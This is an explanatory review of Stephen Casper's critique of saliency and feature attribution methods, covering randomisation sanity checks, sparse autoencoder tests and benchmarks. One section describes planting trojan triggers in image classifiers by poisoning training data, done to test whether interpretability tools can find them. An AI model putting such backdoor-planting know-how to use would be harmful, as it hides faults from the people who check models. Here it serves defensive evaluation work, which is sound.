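# Stephen Casper's critique of feature attribution and saliency methods

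## Feature attribution and Casper's case against it

Feature attribution methods, also called saliency methods, score each part of a single input by how much it influenced a machine-learning model's output. For example, they might score every pixel in a photograph that a model labels "greyhound", or every word in a sentence that a model classifies. Researchers usually display these scores, called an attribution map, as a heatmap over the image or as highlighting on the text. Many hundreds of papers deal with these methods, and in some circles "explainability" refers almost entirely to them.

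In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT working on interpretability and adversarial attacks, published a short, harsh assessment of the feature attribution literature. He argued that researchers rarely test the methods properly, that the methods do poorly when tested, and that even good attribution maps would not help much in finding and fixing a model's faults. His assessment depends on a particular view of what interpretability research is for.

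### How the methods work

In *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a feature attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with *d* features and returns *d* importance scores. Because the *d* scores have to account for only one prediction, infinitely many sets of scores fit without further constraints.

One of the earliest methods simply takes the gradient. Write $S_c(x)$ for the score that a network gives to class *c*. The map for an input $x_0$ is

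$$E(x_0) = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x = x_0}$$

A forward pass through the network computes the score, and a backward pass computes its derivative. Each entry of the derivative is the rate at which the score would change if the corresponding pixel became slightly brighter. Near $x_0$, the network is roughly linear, $S_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $x_0$.

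Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The idea comes from linear models, where people multiply a coefficient by the feature's value to see what that term contributed.

Both methods fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. A ReLU, a standard unit in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this function equals $\min(x, 1)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of $x = 0, which represents the absence of the feature, and an input of $x = 2$. Since *x* is the only variable, it must be responsible for the whole increase. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input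 is $2 \times 0 = 0$.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the result is $(2 - 0) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, as it should be. The scores always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. Computing them takes about 20 to 300 calls to the network.

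The baseline matters a good deal. For images it is usually a black picture, so the formula gives any black pixel a score of exactly zero, however much the network relies on it. Even with the baseline fixed, reasonable methods can disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, while a method that averages over the orders in which the features could be switched on attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

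Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal back through a ReLU only if that unit was active on the forward pass. The guided version also discards every negative signal on the way back:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[x^{l} > 0]\cdot \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1} > 0]\cdot R^{l+1}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the ReLU and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal from the layer above. As Wang and colleagues note, a method that discards negative signals cannot identify features that count against a class. It also has the same problem with flat regions. In the example above, the ReLU is off at $x = 2$, so the score is again 0.

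Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early, usually at the last convolutional layer, where an image network holds a stack of coarse grids of activations $A^k$. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, forms the weighted sum of the grids, and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

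*Z* is the number of cells in a grid. When the result is stretched to the size of the image, it highlights regions without the fine edges that pixel-level gradients produce.

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a region of the input, runs the model again and records the change in output. Replacing *x* by 0 in the example gives a change of 1, which is the right answer. But a photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the network's training data. Its score can fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because the covered region mattered, and the two causes are hard to separate.

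This arithmetic doesn't show whether a given map is correct. The chapter *Saliency Maps*, from Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, runs several methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The network labels one photograph, of a dog next to a book, "greyhound". The gradient map covers the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have relied on the book. Nobody can tell which without a ground truth, a known right answer to score the map against. Sundararajan and colleagues had the same problem. They couldn't think of an empirical test that separated errors of the method from errors of the model, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. That was sensible, but a map can satisfy all the axioms and still have no practical use.

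### The engineer's standard

Casper's assessment is part of a series of blog posts that begins with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023). In that post, Casper complains of a "significant gap" between interpretability research and engineering applications. One dataset at the time listed 5,199 interpretability papers, but few of them had led to tools that practitioners used. The sequence therefore judges an interpretation by its usefulness to someone who has to build, check or repair a model. Casper explained in a comment under the post that engineering relevance meant "stuff like fairly simple debugging work" and did not require large advances.

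Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the same comments that research isn't necessarily bad because its current tools are useless. It might have a clear plan that depends on components nobody has built yet. This objection is somewhat persuasive for young research programmes but much less so for feature attribution, because by 2023 the basic gradient map was about ten years old and the literature was already enormous.

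The next post explains the standard with a parable. In 2015 a Google image application labelled many photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers trying to fix such a fault. Alice, a highly skilled analyst of network internals, identifies neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When a colleague edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, it starts classifying many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, notices how few Black people are in it, and proposes retraining the model on more representative data, which mostly solves the problem.

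The moral is that hard and easy methods must meet the same standard, so an interpretability tool should be compared with whatever Bob would have done instead. This rule seems right, and the case against attribution relies heavily on it. The story itself is weak evidence, since Casper made up both researchers and their results. A commenter also pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop classifying anything as a gorilla, which is cruder than either approach.

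Casper then sorts the ways of evaluating an interpretation into three grades. The lowest is intuition, where researchers look at their own results and judge them good. The next is weak or ad hoc measurement, where researchers measure something engineers don't need to know, often with a metric they pick for their own paper. Casper admits to having done this in earlier work. The highest is performance on a useful task, the only grade he thinks should count.

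The example that goes with the grades is a neuron whose visualisation looks like a dog. Calling it a dog neuron on that basis is intuition. Finding that it responds more to dog pictures than to others is a measurement, but a weak one, because the neuron could be doing something more complicated that correlates with dogs. If someone removes the neuron and the network can no longer classify dogs, including dogs unlike those in its data, while everything else still works, then the interpretation has proved useful.

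Casper also divides useful tasks into three kinds. A tool can help people predict how a model will behave on inputs unlike the available data, for example by uncovering a hidden fault. It can guide edits that change the model's behaviour in an intended way. It can also help replace the model with something simpler that does the same job, such as a short program or a decision tree. He argues that this list is exhaustive because one can work with a system's inputs, work with the system itself, or get rid of it.

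The list is narrower than the purposes people had in mind for attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted, among other things, to show a doctor which part of a scan led to a recommendation, and that use doesn't clearly fit any of the three tasks. In a later position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a standard close to Casper's but looser on this point. They would judge interpretability by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside the field. A doctor's decision to trust or ignore a model would presumably qualify.

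### Four papers from NeurIPS

To assess the field, Casper searched the titles of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, for the word "interpretability" and found four. Casper judged that none of them evaluated its technique in a way an engineer would find compelling. Two had little to do with attribution. One traced the influence of training examples on generative models, and the other developed a logical language for describing models and tried it only on decision trees.

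Pan and colleagues (2021) speed up vision transformers, a type of image model, by dropping redundant patches of the image before processing them. They also treat the remaining patches as an attribution map, and write that their method "can obviously better interpret" the parts of objects than earlier ones can. They support this with a set of example pictures, but Casper looked at the pictures and did not find it obvious. This is a clear case of evaluation by intuition, though interpretability was only a side benefit of the paper, and Casper readily credited its main contribution, the faster model.

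Ismail and colleagues (2021) are harder to criticise because they include a quantitative evaluation. They train networks with an added penalty that makes the resulting maps sparser and cleaner, then measure how closely the highlighted features match those needed for classification. Casper objects that the score isn't tied to any practical task, that it tests roughly what the training had already optimised, and that the only comparison is with a random baseline. Earlier research had linked the same kind of penalty to better resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Testing that resistance would have been a useful task, but the paper did not include it.

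Searching by title was a fair way to avoid picking easy targets, but it produced only two papers, from one year of one conference, and one person graded them. The search would also have missed a paper with "saliency", "attribution" or "explanation" in its title. Two papers are too few to support an estimate for a literature of many hundreds, but they show that evaluation this thin could pass review at a top venue.

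### Three claims about attribution

The fourth post, EIS IV, applies this standard to feature attribution. It makes three independent claims, each requiring different evidence.

**Researchers evaluate the methods badly.** Only a broad survey of papers could settle this claim. The post mostly refers back to Pan and Ismail. Some independent support comes from *Saliency Maps*, which mocks the usual procedure as "These explanations look about right, let's publish the paper already" and asks researchers to stop inventing methods and scrutinise the evaluations.

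**The methods perform badly when tested.** Casper cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who found that some maps looked no better than the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any trained model. Casper also cites a few studies of whether maps help predict a network's behaviour, with mostly poor results, and Casper's own benchmark, in which the methods had to locate planted faults called trojans. Performance depends on the method and the task, so this criticism could easily hold for Guided Backpropagation but not for occlusion.

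**The methods could add little even if they worked.** This is the most fundamental objection, because better engineering would not answer it. Casper argues that an attribution map describes how a model handled an input somebody already has, so it cannot help people understand the model very far beyond the available data. He also argues that people could learn the same things about those inputs through exemplar analysis, which is Bob's method of looking at how the model treats actual examples and noticing what the failures have in common.

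The two reasons are not equally secure. A map needs an input almost by definition, but a person can still learn something from it that applies to other inputs. Wang and colleagues mention a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow lets a person extrapolate and predict trouble with a husky in snow, even if the data contain no such picture. Casper could reply that anyone looking through the wolf photographs would have noticed the snow too, so the dispute comes down to the other reason, which is empirical. Casper said that he knew of no paper that had compared attribution with exemplar analysis. He also granted one exception, a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues in which attributions helped people construct inputs that fooled a language classifier.

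### What Casper said later

In May 2023 Casper repeated the argument on the AI safety podcast AXRP, hosted by Daniel Filan. Casper said that if a saliency method ever helps to find a bug, "it's because you already have data that exhibits the bugs". Casper also said that evaluations of these methods had found "more failures than successes", and called this disappointing given how much work had gone into one of the most popular subfields of interpretability.

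In EIS IV, Casper only asked readers whether attribution might have a role in governance. In the interview, he conceded that the methods could help establish legal accountability, for instance when a court has to decide whether a self-driving car's designers were negligent, or when a rejected job applicant suspects that a hiring system used race. Filan found the car example "a bit tenuous", and Casper admitted that the hiring case was a toy example.

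The concession still matters because it greatly weakens the claim that working methods would add little. A court or a rejected applicant starts from a decision that has already been made, so it isn't a problem that the methods need a specific input. But the claim about performance becomes more serious, because an inaccurate map could lead a court to clear a discriminatory system or condemn a fair one.

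Casper softens his verdict differently in the summary post at the end of the original twelve. He repeats that attribution is unlikely to be very important to engineers, but allows that it has indirect uses, such as penalising a network's attribution maps during training to make it more robust against adversarial examples, which doesn't require anyone to read the maps.

Casper has since added three posts to *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which now has fifteen. Judging by their titles, none of the three is about attribution. In the second, from 2024, Casper tightened the general standard for interpretability tools. To count as useful engineering, a tool has to do a task better than other machine-learning techniques can. A higher tier is for tools that make AI safer on balance.

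## Tests with randomised models and edge detectors

To debug a network, a person needs attribution maps that depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by destroying what the network had learned and checking whether the maps changed. Casper relies partly on this study to claim that attribution methods perform badly, but the paper's results are more mixed than EIS IV suggests.

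### Three ways to randomise

In the cascading test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the top layer, nearest the output, with random values and recomputed the maps. They repeated this layer by layer down the network until all of it was random. In a second test, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see which layers each method depended on. They used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and two smaller networks (one convolutional, one a multilayer perceptron) trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

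For the third test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Such a network has only memorised its training set and does no better than chance on new images. They ran this test on the two small datasets and compared the maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map doesn't explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

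"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare how the maps rank pixels by importance, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small patches of the two maps by their means, variances and covariance. The fourth correlates summaries of the edge directions in each map.

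Gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods did not change on any of the networks, however many layers were random. In the shuffled-label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps looked different but still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the correlation included the signs of the attributions. In both methods' maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the absolute values still correlated with those of the original maps. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

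A linear model shows how this happens. Take $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and an image of two pixels, (0, 0.9), where the first pixel is black and the second is nearly white. With trained weights (3, −1), gradient times input gives (0, −0.9). With random weights (−2, 0.5), it gives (0, 0.45). The second pixel therefore lowers the output under the trained weights and raises it under the random ones. But if a heatmap shows absolute values scaled to a maximum of 1, both maps become (0, 1). The black pixel scores zero under any weights. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give the same values as gradient times input here. The plain gradient equals the weights, (3, −1) and then (−2, 0.5), so it doesn't depend on the image.

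The effect is strongest on pictures like the MNIST digits, where the background is zero and the digit shows through whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map, and that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text. Sundararajan and Taly had already replied, correctly, in 2018 that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if the signs are kept, but this only helps people who look at the signs.

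### The edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps for three photographs with the output of an edge detector, and the two looked strikingly similar. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed the randomisation tests, most resembled the edge detector's output.

Saliency maps resemble the output of edge detectors partly because of the architecture of image networks. In a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum over all positions, each pixel feeds into nine units, one through each of the filter's nine weights. The gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights whose units are active. In a uniform region all the units are in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, which changes the gradient and makes the edge appear in the map. This happens even with random weights,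 and it happens with the plain gradient, which passed the tests. So a method can produce maps that look like an edge detector's output without this proving that it ignores the model.

In EIS IV, Casper reproduces the edge detector figure and concludes that some methods do not reliably highlight the features that seem important, and that those that do are not obviously better than an edge detector. This argument is weaker than the original paper's because it judges maps by whether they highlight what seems important. Adebayo and colleagues warn against this, and it counts as evaluation by intuition on Casper's own scale. If a network recognises juncos by the branches they sit on, a correct map will highlight the branch and look wrong. A correct map will also resemble an edge detector's output if the network relies on the birds' outlines.

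The randomisation results are better evidence, and they support Casper's verdict on Guided Backpropagation but not on gradients or Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues hoped the paper would be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

Passing the randomisation test is not enough to make a method useful. A method needs some sensitivity to the weights to help with debugging, because otherwise two networks with different faults would get the same map. But a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass, since its maps would change completely whenever the weights did, even though they would be pure noise.

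A fairly small change can also be enough for a method to pass the tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) adds a competition among labels to gradient times input. The modified method uses the gradients for all the labels instead of only the chosen one, and sets some pixels to zero as irrelevant. The paper claims only that this "possibly" improves the maps.

### Does the choice of task decide the result?

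Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Guided Backpropagation may have failed the randomisation test because of the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network might reasonably do so too. The two maps would then match even if the method were perfect. ImageNet photographs often have one centred object, which could cause the same problem.

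In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the experimenter tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

$S(x; M_t)$ is the saliency map for a model trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random model. A method fails only if the difference between the two maps is about zero.

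They then built tasks in which the label depended on only one part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in each case, and its maps differed from those for a random network, though the plain gradient did equally well.

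This shows that Guided Backpropagation is not generally insensitive to the model, which corrects the 2018 result, but only to a limited extent. The evidence is example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, although they knew the right answers. Averaging over tasks also makes the test easier to pass, because it is usually enough for the maps to differ on one task. They concede that the test may then be too weak to separate the methods. People who use Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs are still working with the kind of image on which its maps barely changed.

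Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that the results also depend on the model. They randomised three networks that locate objects in photographs and used a checklist to score how the saliency maps changed. All four methods, including Guided Backpropagation, scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on an older detector, SSD. On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and integrated gradients 5. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method reduces to the plain gradient on that model. The scores are subjective and based on 15 images, but this explanation follows directly from the method's definition.

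### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between randomisation tests and a test that blurs parts of an image. In the blurring test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet images, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. The faster the network's confidence falls, the better the map identifies what the network relies on. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test, though it does worse than all three under randomisation. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units in each layer, also clearly beat those three on the blurring test. Binder and most of his co-authors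 had helped to invent LRP, so they had some stake in the outcome.

They give two reasons for the contradiction. One is that the similarity measure rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the method seems highly sensitive to the model. Gradients in deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, which gives them an advantage.

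The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers respond strongly to the bird and weakly to the sky, the bird will probably dominate the output of whatever random layers sit above them. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single neuron. By their formula, if one group of inputs is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, preserve even more of the lower layers' activity. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the output scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should then stay similar too, but the cascading test would give it a worse score for doing so.

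Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass. This seems right, but Guided Backpropagation still fails by that standard, because Adebayo and colleagues saw no change in its maps even at the last step of the cascade, when every layer had been randomised. The blurring experiment compared attribution methods only with one another. An edge detector would have been a useful addition, since blurring a bird's outline would probably lower the confidence of almost any bird classifier.

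Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the bottom layer up. Gradient-based methods scored worse under this version and Guided Backpropagation's score barely changed, as expected from Binder's argument. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. If the averaging worked as intended, noise explains only a small part of the original differences between methods.

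The other version drops the comparison of maps. It measures how much the complexity $\xi$ of a map rises when the whole network becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores. The rankings changed a great deal, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient methods. However, a histogram discards pixel positions, so a map could keep the bird's outline and still score well if the spread of its values changed. This version therefore doesn't test for the failure that Adebayo and colleagues reported.

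Hedström and colleagues found that the outputs of all ten methods changed to some degree, which is enough to pass a yes-or-no test, but all ten scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, ranked below a random map. The repaired tests aren't very reliable either. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the complexity version between 0.55 and 0.74.

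### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Researchers have since applied randomisation tests to the tools that have largely replaced attribution maps in work on language models. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, called latents, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one recognisable concept. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to pick out the words that activate the latent.

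In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. On the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores differ between trained and random one-layer transformers.

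The latents themselves differed. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The autoencoders had therefore captured a difference that the scores did not reflect, so the result is stronger evidence against the scores than against the autoencoders. An objection similar to Yona and Greenfeld's also applies here. Most words are rare, and a random network may preserve that pattern, so "responds to this word" can correctly describe a latent in a random model. Chess may differ in this respect, as Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

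Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed one half of it at random values, or held it close to them, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour. The last comparison is the most damaging by Casper's standard, because editing is a useful task. But the baselines were only partly random, because the other half could still learn and, in one version, each direction in the random half could turn by up to 37 degrees.

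Another experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by using artificial data with 3,200 known features. In its more realistic setting, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth, TopK, which Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. It recovered 99.9% in a simpler setting where all features were equally common.

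*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar failures from across the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparently significant brain activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues propose running every interpretability method on many randomised copies of a network and reporting how often the random copies do as well as the real one, a test they still consider "a very low bar".

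They tried it on probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. Probes for sentiment on BERT, a language model from 2018, did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 20 randomised copies at any layer. The test is demanding with only 20 copies, because a single copy that matches the real network raises the p-value to 2/21, or about 0.095. Probes for parts of speech still beat the random copies in BERT's middle layers, as did probes for the locations of places in the last layers of a small Pythia model.

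## Tests with planted faults

Randomisation tests can show that a map doesn't depend on the model, but not that a map is right. Checking that requires a ground truth, which researchers can create by planting a fault. If they train a network to label any picture with a smiley-face sticker a bullfrog, they know which pixels cause that answer and can check whether a map marks them.

### Casper's trojan benchmark

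In *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a standard image classifier. Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles covering the whole image, and four were ordinary objects such as a fork. To plant a patch trojan, they pasted a 64-by-64-pixel patch into one in every 3,000 of the 224-by-224-pixel training images and changed the label. Such a trigger need not appear in any test set, so nobody can find it just by looking through the network's mistakes. Casper counts this as an advantage because test data also miss the flaws that matter most in practice.

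The attribution test used only the patches. Casper and colleagues took 16 methods from Captum, an open-source library, ran them on 100 images containing a patch, and compared each map with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere.

The paper's two versions reach roughly opposite findings on whether most methods beat an edge detector, though occlusion did best in both. The first version, which EIS IV reports, scored each map by its average absolute difference from the mask (the L1 distance). Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except occlusion nearly always scored worse than a blank map of zeros. The final version added a second network, VGG19, dropped the blank map and scored by Pearson correlation. In that version, most methods struggled to beat the edge detector, and only occlusion beat it consistently.

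### Why the measure matters

The patch covers 4,096 of 50,176 pixels, or 8.2% of the image. A blank map is therefore wrong by 1 on 8.2% of the pixels and right everywhere else, which gives it an error of only 0.082. Some invented maps show how the two measures treat this:

| Map | L1 error (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blank | 0.08163 | undefined |
| One correct pixel, zero elsewhere | 0.08161 | 0.01 |
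| A quarter of the patch, zero elsewhere | 0.0612 | 0.48 |
| The whole patch, ±0.1 elsewhere | 0.0918 | 0.94 |

The last map marks the trigger perfectly over faint background noise, and anyone looking at it would spot the trigger at once. Yet it scores worse than the blank map, which in turn scores worse than the map with one correct pixel.

In general, let $\bar m$ be the average score on the patch and $\bar a$ the average absolute score off it. With $p = 0.0816$, the error is $p(1 - \bar m) + (1 - p)\bar a$, so a map beats the blank only if

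$$\bar m > \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar a = 11.25\,\bar a$$

If the scores on the patch are all positive, this requires more than half of the map's total score to fall on 8.2% of the image. The requirement is strict but not absurd, but a map that narrowly misses it gets no more credit than one that misses it completely.

The L1 distance also favors faint maps. Halving every value in the last map lowers its error from 0.092 to 0.087, although the map carries the same information. An edge detector draws strong lines all over a photograph, so its L1 error is high, which probably explains why most methods beat it in the first version but not in the second. Correlation is the better choice because it ignores overall brightness.

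Casper gives much the same warning in EIS IV. A map can show a person that the trigger matters without covering all of it, so a map that scores worse than a blank one can still be informative. But he adds that the blank map is a weak baseline, since one well-placed pixel can beat it. Both points are correct, and together they suggest that comparing a map with a blank one is weak evidence of whether the map is useful. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) conclude from the first version's results that most of the methods could approximately locate the trigger, which is nearly the opposite of the impression EIS IV leaves.

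The final version's results are also less uniform than its summary suggests. Six methods beat the edge detector on average: occlusion, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME, Shapley value sampling and the plain gradient. The first five work by changing parts of the input and observing the output. Casper and colleagues tested six methods of that type, and five beat the edge detector, compared with one of the ten based on gradients. The margins were modest except for occlusion's.

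The test may suit occlusion particularly well, because a trojan patch is a compact square that causes the wrong answer by itself, and occlusion covers compact regions one at a time. The paper acknowledges that occlusion is known to work poorly for very small features, very large ones, and sets of features that act together.

Two of the four patch trojans worked on only one class of image. For example, a green star made the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but was not supposed to affect how it classified other objects. A correct map for an image of a wallet with the star should therefore highlight the wallet to some extent, but scoring the map against the mask would count that as an error.

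In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) came to a similar conclusion about edge detectors from a different test. They hid shapes made of four blocks in noisy 64-by-64 images, trained networks to tell the shapes apart, and scored 16 methods by how much importance each assigned to the shapes. When neighbouring background pixels were correlated, a simple edge detector beat nearly all the methods on two of the four tasks.

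Clark and colleagues' ground truth has a problem that Casper's mostly avoids. Suppose one pixel records an object's brightness plus the lighting, and another records only the lighting. A good network subtracts the second from the first. The lighting pixel by itself carries no information about the label, so Clark and colleagues treat any importance given to it as a mistake. But the network uses that pixel, so a method that reports what influenced the output should mark it. Their scores therefore measure whether maps reveal what matters in the data more than whether they reveal what matters to the network.

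### Reconstructing the trigger

The other half of Casper's benchmark tested feature synthesis, which builds new inputs that make the model behave in a chosen way, without needing data that contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues used nine methods to produce pictures for each of the 12 trojans. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all the methods combined, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method let people identify the trigger more than 50% of the time on average, and none worked in general for the style triggers. The combined pictures did best overall. The best individual methods came from Casper's own earlier work, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

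In the final version, Casper and colleagues claim that synthesis does "more with less" than attribution, since it succeeds fairly often without being given the trigger. Synthesis does need less, but the benchmark doesn't show which type of tool is more accurate, because they scored attribution by correlation with a mask and synthesis by people's answers to a multiple-choice question. If people had answered the same question after seeing the attribution maps laid over the trojaned images, they might well have scored close to 100%, because the smiley face is visible in the image. They would probably have done as well with no map. The benchmark does support Casper's argument that attribution needs data that already show the fault.

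### Four ordinary bugs

For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults more ordinary than trojans: a misleading background, wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights, and inputs of a kind the model was never trained on. They reported scores for fifteen methods.

For the first bug, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network sorted pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them at 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. The researchers used SSIM, the patch-by-patch similarity index from the 2018 randomisation tests, to compare the attribution maps with two ground truths. One put all the importance on the background, and the other weighted this by the method's own map of the background without the animal. Scores against the second ground truth ranged from 0.78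 to 0.98, compared with nearly zero for random noise, and the researchers concluded that the methods had detected the bug.

The second ground truth inflates scores because part of it comes from the method being tested. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.98 on it but 0.075 on the first. Most of the other methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the first, so the conclusion still holds for them, though the result is less impressive.

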